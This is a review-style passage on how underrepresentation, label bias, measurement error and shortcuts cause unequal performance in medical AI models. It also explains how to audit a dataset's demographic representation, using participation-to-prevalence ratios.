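Larrazabal and colleagues changed the training data themselves instead of comparing existing models, so their study establishes cause more firmly than most. Its limits are that software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, and that a significant difference in AUC is not necessarily large enough to change many diagnoses. Later results have been mixed. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, cite two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which performance on women's medical images stayed the same or fell in some cases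 as the proportion of women in the training data rose.

### Skin lesions on dark skin

Larrazabal and colleagues created a shortage of patients to study its effects, but dermatology datasets already had too few patients with dark skin. Until 2022, no public dataset had biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin with which to measure the effects of this shortage. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 208 showed the lightest skin (types I and II on the Fitzpatrick scale) and 207 showed the darkest (types V and VI). The team matched the patients in these two groups as closely as possible by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph, to make it less likely that something other than skin tone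 caused a difference in performance.

The team then tested three existing models. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were trained mostly on images of white patients, and ModelDerm on images of white and Asian patients. The table gives each model's AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions. For the two models whose parameters the team could change, it also gives the AUC after fine-tuning (further training) on part of the new image set.

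| Model | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, fine-tuned | Dark skin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm was no better than chance. But most of the decline from their original test results also occurred on light skin. The new images included uncommon diseases and were ordinary clinical photographs, whereas HAM 10000 was trained only on images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. With uncommon diseases excluded, ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared, while the other two models still did worse on dark skin. That comparison included only 16 cancers on dark skin.

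The models' cut-offs worsened the errors. Daneshjou and colleagues kept the cut-offs from each model's original test data, as a company selling a finished product would probably do. ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin, where it flagged a larger proportion of benign lesions (32%) than of cancers.

The HAM 10000 model clearly illustrates the effect of a misplaced cut-off. On light skin, it ranked lesions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but detected only 2% of cancers because almost every lesion scored below the cut-off. It had detected 68% in its original test. The failure affected all skin tones, so the likely cause was the change in the kind of image. The same failure can occur in a patient group whose scores are unusually low.

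Fine-tuning closed the gap between light and dark skin, and performance improved on both. It used 60% of the images, including only about 124 of dark skin, which is encouraging for hospitals that cannot collect tens of thousands of photographs. However, the images used for fine-tuning and testing came from the same clinics and the same kind of camera. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the model to features specific to Stanford's photographs, and that part would not carry over to another hospital. Each test also included only about ten cancers on dark skin, although the team averaged the results over 20 random splits of the images.

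Training methods designed to make models more robust did not close the gap. Daneshjou and colleagues tried three of them on DeepDerm's original data, and its AUC on dark skin stayed at 0.50 or below. They conclude that the lack of diverse training data was the limiting factor. Their result only partly supports this, because the methods grouped images by source rather than by skin tone and so could not specifically give more weight to images of dark skin.

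More recent studies still find that accuracy differs by skin type. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 review, pooled 18 studies and found an overall AUC of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be higher on skin types I to III than on types IV to VI. It also fell substantially in community clinics and with smartphone photographs, so a patient with dark skin who uses a phone app may be at a disadvantage for both reasons.

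### Kidney injury in women veterans

In the skin study, adding patients from the missing group seemed to solve much of the problem. The result was less clear-cut in a study of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients. In 2019, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs published a model that predicted the condition up to 48 hours ahead. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports that women made up only 6.38% of the patients in the data and that the model performed worse for them.

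Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan rebuilt a version of the model to test whether the shortage of women was to blame. They used data from 278,813 stays at 118 veterans' hospitals and 165,359 stays at their own university hospital, where half of the patients were women. Their version consisted of 160 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient's data. They trained it on veterans, then added ten more trees trained on the Michigan patients. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* presents adding trees as a way for hospitals to adapt an existing model instead of building one from scratch.

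The table shows the AUC for predicting severe kidney injury (stage 3 or worse) before and after the extension.

| Patients tested | Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Original | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Michigan | Extended | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Veterans | Original | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Veterans | Extended | 0.83 | 0.69 |

At Michigan, the extension improved predictions for both sexes and roughly halved the gap. Among veterans, it did not help women. Cao and colleagues then selected Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in average age, ethnicity and rates of kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model worked about as well for them as for other Michigan women, which suggests that these characteristics were not the reason for the poor results among women veterans. The team thinks differences in how veterans' hospitals treat women are a more likely explanation. For example,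 if doctors there order tests for women at different times or for different reasons, the same blood result could mean something different.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the small number of women in the training data cannot fully explain the gap. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because all the women they added were Michigan patients. The number of women veterans stayed the same, and adding more of them might have helped. A safer conclusion is that data from women in one hospital system could not replace data from women in another. A dataset with plenty of women overall may therefore still have too few women treated at veterans' hospitals.

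The size of the gap among veterans is also uncertain. The test data divided each hospital stay into six-hour periods, and only 88 of the 41,443 periods for women counted as leading up to severe kidney injury. With the original model, the 95% confidence interval for the women's AUC ran from 0.65 to 0.77, so the gap's apparent growth from 13 points to 14 after the extension could easily be chance. For kidney injury of any severity, which is far more common, the original model's gap among veterans was small (0.82 for men and 0.79 for women).

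Other kidney models have not had this problem. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024), researchers trained intensive care models on one sex and tested them on the other. The models transferred without difficulty after the researchers corrected for differences in how common the condition was. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (February 2026) reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men. Doctors monitor nearly everyone in intensive care closely, so differences in testing between women and men may matter less there than on ordinary wards. On this evidence, a shortage of women in kidney injury data sometimes causes worse predictions for them, depending on the hospital and the outcome.

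### Large pretrained models

The models in the experiments from 2020 to 2022 were all small by current standards. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large general model trained on a huge collection of images or text, and fine-tune it for a particular task. Results so far suggest that this earlier training only partly reduces the need for patients from each group.

*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) describes an experiment similar to that of Larrazabal and colleagues. Researchers trained an extra component for each of several foundation models to recognise diseases in CheXpert, using X-rays of men, women or both. Training on both usually gave the best performance, but most models still showed some difference between patient groups. The exception was DINOv2, a general image model, which had no significant gaps but the lowest typical score.

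A small gap between groups can mean that a model is weak for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that, among models that write radiology reports from chest X-rays, several general and medical ones had small differences between demographic groups on MIMIC-CXR but performed substantially worse overall than the best models. The paper's fine-tuning method, designed to reduce such differences, narrowed the gaps between age groups and between women and men on PadChest, while overall performance remained comparable to that of the best existing model. Better training can therefore remove part of a gap without data from new patients, at least when the dataset already includes enough people from each group.

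The gaps may be larger for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, notes that evaluations of foundation models for chest X-rays have found larger disparities for such patients, including Black women. Scarcity is a plausible reason, since each added characteristic leaves fewer patients in the group, but label quality may also differ between groups.

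Alloula and colleagues offer an explanation for why having more patients from a group helps in some cases and makes no difference in others. They first trained models on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on 11 versions of the training data, all of the same size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The medical tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR and classifying skin lesions in HAM10000.

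The results varied widely. The X-ray models worked equally well on older patients whether the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of older patients or included none. Patients with support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, made up less than a fifth of the initial training data, yet adding more of them brought no improvement. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been fine-tuned on any of them. Alloula and colleagues checked whether groups benefited more if they had been rare in the initial training data, had poor results to begin with or had an unusual proportion of positive cases. None of these consistently predicted which groups would benefit.

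One hypothesis is that a group's sensitivity to its share of the training data depends on how the pretrained model represents patients. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and its final layer turns that list into a diagnosis. If older and younger patients with the same diagnosis have similar lists, a rule learned from younger patients also works for older ones. If their lists form separate clusters, the model needs examples from both groups. In experiments, groups with more clearly separated clusters tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data.

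If only a model's final layer changes, the earlier layers give each patient a fixed list of numbers, and the difference between two groups' lists limits how much their detection rates can differ. Alloula and colleagues measure this difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the groups in the probability that a patient's list falls within any one region. If this distance is at most 0.02 among patients with the disease, a final layer that detects 90% of cases in one group must detect between 88% and 92% in the other, whatever mix of patients it was trained on. This guarantee does not cover fine-tuning that changes the whole network, for which the evidence is experimental.

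These findings contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues less than they seem to. The 2020 models were pretrained only on everyday photographs, so a model then trained on men's chest X-rays had been trained on none from women. The models of Alloula and colleagues were pretrained on data from both groups, even when the fine-tuning data left one out. A foundation model may therefore reduce the number of patients a hospital has to add, provided its pretraining data included the group.

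Developers could use this measure of separation to decide which patients to recruit, and Alloula and colleagues try it on two foundation models that process both images and text. But to calculate it, developers need at least some images from the group and a record of who belongs to it. They could not calculate it for children in a dataset that includes only adults, or for an ethnic group that the hospital recorded as "Other".

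## When adding patients does not remove the bias

Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's error includes a floor, the error that remains no matter how many of the group's patients are in the dataset. If one group's floor is much higher than another's, counting patients will not reveal most of the problem. Wrong labels, inaccurate instruments, and a model's reliance on clues unrelated to the disease can all raise the floor.

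### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so software ranks patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

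The algorithm examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, which its developers used as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. According to the paper, correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, the algorithm was excluding about six in ten of the Black patients who should have received that help.

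Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing the label from spending to a more direct measure of medical need made the selection fairer and more accurate, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The same problem is likely wherever an algorithm predicts spending and equally ill patients receive unequal care.

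Label bias is an error in the recorded answer that differs between patient groups. Even a perfectly representative dataset can have it. Suppose a model uses cost as a measure of illness, and patients with heart failure and diabetes cost an average of $12,000 a year in one group and $8,000 in another, although they are equally ill. A model trained on a million patients would learn this difference more precisely than one trained on 1,000, so it would predict costs better but be just as unfair.

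Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing subgroup performance on the recorded costs would not have revealed the bias. The same paper introduces AEquity, a method for detecting biased labels. In a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, AEquity could still identify which of several possible labels, including total costs and the number of active chronic conditions, would lead to the least bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed conventional validation, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

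### Oxygen readings and skin tone

A dataset can also contain measurements that are less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates blood oxygen from how much light the blood absorbs, and skin pigment can distort the reading. The reference method, a test of blood from an artery, takes longer and is more painful.

Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in intensive care patients and found that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled readings from several manufacturers, so the result may not apply to every model. A more recent analysis, in *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026), grouped people by skin tone instead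 of race. It counted a case as missed if the oximeter showed 90% or more when the arterial level was below 90%. This happened in 6.6% of readings from people with light skin, 6.2% from those with medium skin and 18.9% from those with dark skin, although the devices agreed acceptably with the blood test on average.

These errors pass into health records and then into datasets, as *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) points out. A patient with an arterial oxygen saturation of 86% and an oximeter reading of 92% appears well in the data. If a model learns to predict deterioration from such readings, recruiting more patients with dark skin adds more records with the same error.

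Subtracting each group's average error from pulse oximeter readings does not remove the bias. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that detection rates would still differ between groups because the distributions of their readings differ in more than the average. For example, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry* found that readings for Black patients in American veterans' hospitals were less precise as well as too high on average.

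Imprecise readings can mislead even after a correction has removed their average error. Suppose two patients both have a true level of 86%, and their corrected readings are right on average. The first patient's readings have a standard deviation of two percentage points, so about 2% of them will reach 90% and look reassuring. The second patient's have a standard deviation of four points, so about 16% will. Data from more patients would improve the estimate of the average error, but getting a more precise reading for an individual patient requires a better device or a blood test.

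The harm to patients is less certain than the measurement error. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* cites research linking reliance on oximeters during the COVID-19 pandemic to more intensive care admissions and deaths among non-white patients. But a systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too few comparable studies to conclude firmly whether the consequences differ between groups.

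Race is also an imprecise substitute for skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a recent study of 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, measured skin tone with a handheld instrument. All five oximeters it tested read too high when oxygen was low, which is more dangerous than reading too low.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Blood tests can show that an oximeter is wrong, but chest X-ray datasets rarely include an independent check of the diagnosis. This makes it hard to tell why models miss more disease in some groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public datasets, separately and combined, to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease. They then measured how often the models classified sick patients as healthy.

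In MIMIC-CXR, the models wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or Hispanic, under 20, or on Medicaid, a public insurance programme mainly for people on low incomes. The error rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. The models also raised fewer false alarms in the affected groups, so they were favouring "healthy" predictions rather than making more errors of every kind.

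A shortage of patients might explain the result for those under 20, who accounted for 2.2% of the MIMIC-CXR images, but it is unlikely to explain the result for women, who accounted for 48%. The pattern also differed in ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the models missed more disease in men and in patients over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s relied on only 37 images.

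Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that this experiment could not show whether the models were at fault. One reason is that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 21% of Black women under 40 had no sign of disease, compared with 9% of those over 40. When a model uses a single cut-off for everyone, such differences are enough to produce unequal error rates. Developers can correct these by reweighting the data or adjusting the cut-offs.

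Bernhardt and colleagues' more serious objection concerns the labels. If doctors recorded some sick patients as healthy, as with peripheral artery disease, a model that detects the disease in those patients appears to be wrong, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes matches every label and appears perfect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same datasets, so both sets would contain the same mistakes. Adding patients with labels of this kind would not help. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one.

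The two teams disagree less than this exchange suggests. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. The experiment showed that the models' errors differed between groups but did not separate the possible causes.

Later studies have not settled the question. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found similar patterns in newer models trained on both images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of sick patients these models classified as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The objection about labels also applies to this result.

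*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) offers some evidence against that objection. Radiologists who read CheXpert images disagreed at similar rates for most patient groups, with a somewhat larger difference by age, and the paper concludes that label errors are probably not a major cause of bias. But disagreement measures only random error. If radiologists all tend to miss the same disease in the same group, they will agree on the wrong label.

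### Why results differ between women and men

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women in CheXpert, and links the gap to the larger number of men in the data. Anatomy is another possible explanation. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can obscure the lower lungs, which makes X-rays of women harder to interpret, even for radiologists.

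In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested both explanations on CheXpert and the NIH dataset. Like Larrazabal and colleagues, they varied the proportion of women in the training data (0%, 50% and 100%). They included only one X-ray per patient, because some patients had dozens and one had 184.

The proportion of women in the training data affected the results but did not fully explain them. For pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, the models did better on men in the NIH dataset, even when trained only on women, but better on women in CheXpert. If a fixed anatomical difference caused the gap, it should favor the same sex in both datasets.

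To test the effect of breast tissue more directly, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on one of the two datasets, NIH or CheXpert, and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, including for models trained on CheXpert. This suggests that the gap came from the NIH test data, perhaps from wrong labels, differences in image quality or a different mix of patients. They found signs of many wrong "no finding" labels, especially in the NIH data, but could not identify the cause of the gap.

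### Shortcuts and new hospitals

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. Missing a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain is particularly serious, because patients waiting for a diagnosis have usually not been given one yet. More X-rays from the same hospital would probably contain the same association.

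Features of an image can matter more than the patient's demographic characteristics. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into groups of similar images. A model for detecting an enlarged heart was 61% accurate in the worst of these groups, compared with 80% in the worst group defined by the dataset's records. The groups corresponded more closely to the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices than to ethnicity or sex.

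Models might also use age, sex or race as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict demographic characteristics from each model's internal representation of an image. The more accurate the classifier was, the more the model's error rates tended to differ between demographic groups. For models that identified healthy X-rays, the correlation was 0.82 for age. This does not prove that the models used age, since a model can represent a characteristic without using it to make predictions.

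The largest differences, up to 30 percentage points, were between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The two groups contributed similar proportions of the images (13.8% and 15.1%), so unequal representation is unlikely to explain the gap.

Training methods designed to reduce gaps in error rates between demographic groups could largely close them within MIMIC-CXR with little loss in overall AUC, although this sometimes made calibration less equal across groups. The improvement often did not carry over to images from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on those images.

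One model trained on CheXpert classified sick patients as healthy at almost the same rate for women and men in that dataset. When Yang and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Across 42 tests on other datasets, choosing the model that contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps than choosing the one that had been fairest on its original data. This may help developers select a model, but a hospital still needs to test it on its own patients.

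### Adding data from other hospitals

Hospitals with too few patients of their own to train a model often add data from elsewhere. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this with 12 American hospitals from a large intensive care database. They trained models to predict death, using data from 1,500 patients per hospital. Adding patients from one hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

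Adding patients reduces random error, but it can also make the training data less like the target population. If a hospital has 1,500 patients and adds 4,500 from places with different patients or treatments, three-quarters of its training data come from elsewhere. Shen and colleagues measured how different two hospitals were by training a classifier to guess which one a patient came from. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the clinical model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

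When the overall result improved, the worst-served group did not always benefit. At that hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals reduced accuracy in the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to small samples. For example, the hospital had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven. The experiment shows that adding data can lower overall performance, but it provides much weaker evidence about the effect on small groups.

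In a follow-up study, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used the same 12 hospitals and found no reliable relationship between the number or proportion of a group's patients added and the change in accuracy for that group. Similarity between hospitals did not predict the change either. Accuracy for Black patients rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points with the best choice of added hospital and fell by 4.1 with the worst.

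A better predictor of accuracy was whether the model flagged the right proportion of a group's patients. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts that 4% will, it must be wrong about at least 6% of them. Adding data that brought the two percentages closer tended to improve accuracy. This relationship is partly arithmetic, and a developer needs outcomes from the target hospital to use it.

Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the added data carefully and then recalibrating the model. Their results support this more clearly for white patients than for others. With the worst choice of hospital, recalibration turned a loss of 3.4 percentage points for white patients into a gain of 1.2, but increased the loss for Black patients from 4.1 points to 5.9.

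### More patients, a different model or better measurements

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance as a way to decide which remedy a gap calls for. "Bias" here has its narrow statistical meaning, not the general sense of unfairness.

| Part of the error | Meaning | Remedy if it differs between groups |
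|---|---|---|
| Variance | Predictions change depending on which patients happen to be in the training data | More patients from the group with higher variance |
| Bias | The model's typical prediction is worse than the best possible one, often because the model is too simple | A different, usually more flexible, model |
| Noise | Even the best possible model makes errors with the information recorded | Additional or better measurements |

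Suppose a model's error is 10% in one group (6 points of noise, 2 of bias and 2 of variance) and 18% in another (7 of noise, 2 of bias and 9 of variance). Variance accounts for 7 points of the 8-point gap, so adding patients from the second group could remove most of it. If that group instead had 14 points of noise and 2 of variance, its error would still be 18%, but adding patients would barely reduce it.

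Developers can estimate the effect of adding patients by training the model on increasingly large samples and plotting each group's error. If the gap between groups keeps shrinking, that suggests variance is causing it. If the curves level off at different heights, bias or noise is more likely. Trying another type of model on the same data helps distinguish bias from noise, because noise does not depend on the model. Noise is difficult to estimate for complex data such as images.

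Chen and colleagues used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston to predict death in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank as the training data grew. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so the team suggests collecting more information about such patients, or more cases from the same population.

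They conclude that collecting more patients is often enough to improve fairness. This conclusion is more optimistic than the 2026 results, partly because their method assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones, which may not be true of patients from another hospital.

The method also assumes the labels are correct, and its designers explicitly exclude historical bias in them. It can attribute the effect of an imprecise oximeter to noise if the outcome is accurate. It cannot detect the fault in the cost algorithm, because all three parts could be equal for Black and white patients while the algorithm still predicted the wrong outcome.

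### Which causes a document could reveal

The cost problem would be the easiest to find in a document, because a single line naming the label as future healthcare cost is enough to raise doubts about the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether what a model predicts is an appropriate substitute for patients' outcomes or needs. The algorithm's developers knew they were predicting cost, but that information helps only if a reader also knows that spending differs between equally ill patients.

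Readers can also spot measurement problems if the document names the device and explains how staff recorded skin tone. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* describes an acute care dataset that includes skin tone, so developers can check for differences themselves. For X-rays, a document could state whether radiologists or software assigned the labels, how common each disease is in each group and how many patients had chest drains. The document could reveal systematic underdiagnosis only if someone had checked the labels against better evidence, such as a later scan or biopsy.

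Establishing whether a model relies on a shortcut or will work fairly at another hospital requires testing the model, not just describing the data. Patient characteristics are also not a dependable guide to which data to add. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, differences between hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how much performance dropped when a model trained at one hospital was used at another.

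## How to measure who is represented in a dataset

A developer needs to know which groups are underrepresented, and by how much, before deciding whether to collect data from more patients. An auditor defines the target population, finds a reference source that describes it, and counts the dataset's patients by group, including those whose group is unknown. The auditor then compares the dataset with the target population and checks whether each group is large enough to test a model on.

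In this invented example, a hospital has 12,000 scans, one per patient, and wants to train a model to detect a disease that 5% of the patients have. One group makes up 3% of the dataset (360 patients) but 12% of the target population.

### The target population and the reference source

The description of the target population has to be specific enough for someone to count the people in it, such as "adults in this region whose doctors suspect the disease" rather than "patients."

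A census is the easiest reference to obtain, but it covers healthy people as well as sick ones, and few diseases are equally common in every group. Multiplying census counts by disease rates can correct for this, as *Participation of Older Adults in Clinical Trials for New Drug Applications* does for five conditions, including heart failure. Suppose a region has 800,000 people under 65, of whom 1% have heart failure, and 200,000 older people, of whom 8% have it. Older people are then only a fifth of the residents but 16,000 of the 24,000 patients, or two-thirds, so a heart failure dataset that matched the census would have far too few of them.

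Disease registries and insurance claims count patients directly. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery and Cataract Surgery* used claims from Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, to estimate that 22.9% of people with the most common form of glaucoma are Black and 53.7% are women. But a claim exists only if a person had insurance and a doctor made the diagnosis. Registries have the same weakness. Batchelor, Coylewright and colleagues (2026) warn in *Achieving Representation in Cardiovascular Device Clinical Research* that registries of heart device patients tend to underrepresent marginalized groups, who have less access to primary care and get fewer tests and referrals.

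If the reference data underrepresent the same group as the dataset, the dataset looks more representative than it is. For example, if the invented group made up 6% of patients in a registry instead of the true 12%, its shortfall would appear to be twofold instead of fourfold. Some groups have no reference figure. *Demographic Representation in Clinical Trials for Transthyretin-Associated Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a review of trials for a rare heart disease, could assess only white and Black participants because it had no incidence data for anyone else.

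A hospital that plans to use a model only on its own patients might compare the dataset with its recent admissions. This is reasonable for predicting how the model will perform there next year, but it cannot show who never reaches the hospital, because both sources include only people who did. To find out who is missing, the auditor needs figures for the hospital's catchment, the area it is supposed to serve.

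The right reference therefore depends on the question, and an audit can use more than one. *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* (Whitney, Baughan and colleagues, 2023) examined the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection of scans that began with COVID-19. It compared all MIDRC patients with the 2020 census. For patients who had tested positive for COVID-19, it used national case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as the reference.

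### Counting groups and their combinations

*The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness of biomedical datasets* (Chicco, Fabris and Jurman, 2025) proposes ten questions for rating a dataset and its documentation. The fifth, on subpopulations, asks for three kinds of distribution.

| Distribution | Meaning | In the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How many patients fall into each category of one characteristic | 360 patients from the group, 11,640 others |
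| Joint | How a characteristic combines with other important variables, above all the label | 18 of the 360 have the disease |
| Expected | The pattern that outside evidence predicts | About 5% of the group should have the disease |

The marginal distribution is the easiest to find and the least informative. Suppose 72 of the group's 360 patients had the disease instead of 18. The group would still make up 3% of the dataset, but its disease rate would be 20% rather than the 5% expected from studies, which would suggest that its members reach this hospital only when they are very ill. Only comparing the joint and expected distributions would reveal this second representation gap, which is in the kind of cases the dataset contains.

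Chicco and colleagues also ask how the curators obtained the demographic information, for instance from patients themselves or from an outside annotator. They rated 12 datasets and found that documentation very rarely described joint distributions. Paquid, a dataset on ageing and dementia, was an exception because its documentation discusses how common dementia is by age and sex. A high score on this question does not show that a dataset represents patients well, because a dataset with no patients from a group could earn full marks if its documentation reported that fact properly.

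Differences in age and sex can also distort comparisons between datasets. *Apples-to-Apples* compared how common five findings were in CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, two public chest X-ray collections that both label them. All five were more common in CheXpert. Reweighting CheXpert's patients to match the age and sex mix of ChestX-ray14 shrank the differences by between a quarter and two-fifths. For edema (excess fluid in the lungs), about 68% of the difference remained, so age and sex explain only part of it.

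Subgroups quickly become small when characteristics are combined. Dividing the 360 patients by sex and three age bands gives six subgroups, which average 60 patients and three cases of the disease each. *Data Subcard*, by Bahiru, Ordonez and Kakadiaris, describes a tool that calculates each group's share of the records and the rate of each outcome within every combination of groups. But a rate based on three patients is very unreliable, and an auditor who examines enough combinations will find some alarming rates by chance.

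### Patients whose group is unknown

Missing values can reverse an audit's result. Suppose the hospital has no record of group membership for 1,200 of its 12,000 patients, so the 360 are only the known members. If none of the 1,200 belong to the group, its share is 3%. If all of them do, it is 13%, slightly more than its share of the target population. Leaving the 1,200 out gives 3.3%, which is a fair estimate only if members of the group were as likely as other patients to have their membership recorded.

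Dulaney and Virostko (2024), in *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, took this last approach in auditing the largest public repository of cancer scans. They left out patients whose race or ethnicity was unknown, as well as entire studies that didn't provide this information. Only 30% of the archive's 179 human studies provided race, and 25% provided ethnicity. Their results describe the better documented part of the archive, and the rest might be more or less diverse.

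An auditor should therefore publish the number of unknowns beside every percentage. Giving the lowest and highest possible shares as well, here 3% and 13%, shows readers how much the missing records could change the figure.

### The participation-to-prevalence ratio

The simplest comparison divides one share by the other. Researchers who study clinical trials use it under the name participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR):

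PPR = group's share of the dataset ÷ group's share of the reference population

For the invented group, this is 3% ÷ 12% = 0.25. By a common convention, which Batchelor and colleagues follow, a ratio below 0.8 means underrepresentation, 0.8 to 1.2 means adequate representation, and above 1.2 means overrepresentation. The dataset would need 1,440 patients from the group instead of 360 to reach a ratio of 1 at the same total size.

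Dulaney and Virostko report relative differences, which convert into this ratio. American Indian and Alaska Native patients were represented at 47.7% below their share of American cancer patients (a ratio of 0.52) and Black patients at 35.8% below (0.64). Hispanic patients were 14.7% below, and their ratio of 0.85 would count as adequate.

Those overall ratios hide large differences between cancers. For Black patients, the overall ratio was 0.64, but it was 1.31 in breast cancer studies, 0.41 in lung cancer studies and zero in skin cancer studies. The overall figure would therefore not help a developer building a skin cancer model. The lung figure mostly describes one large screening trial, which supplied 93% of the patients.

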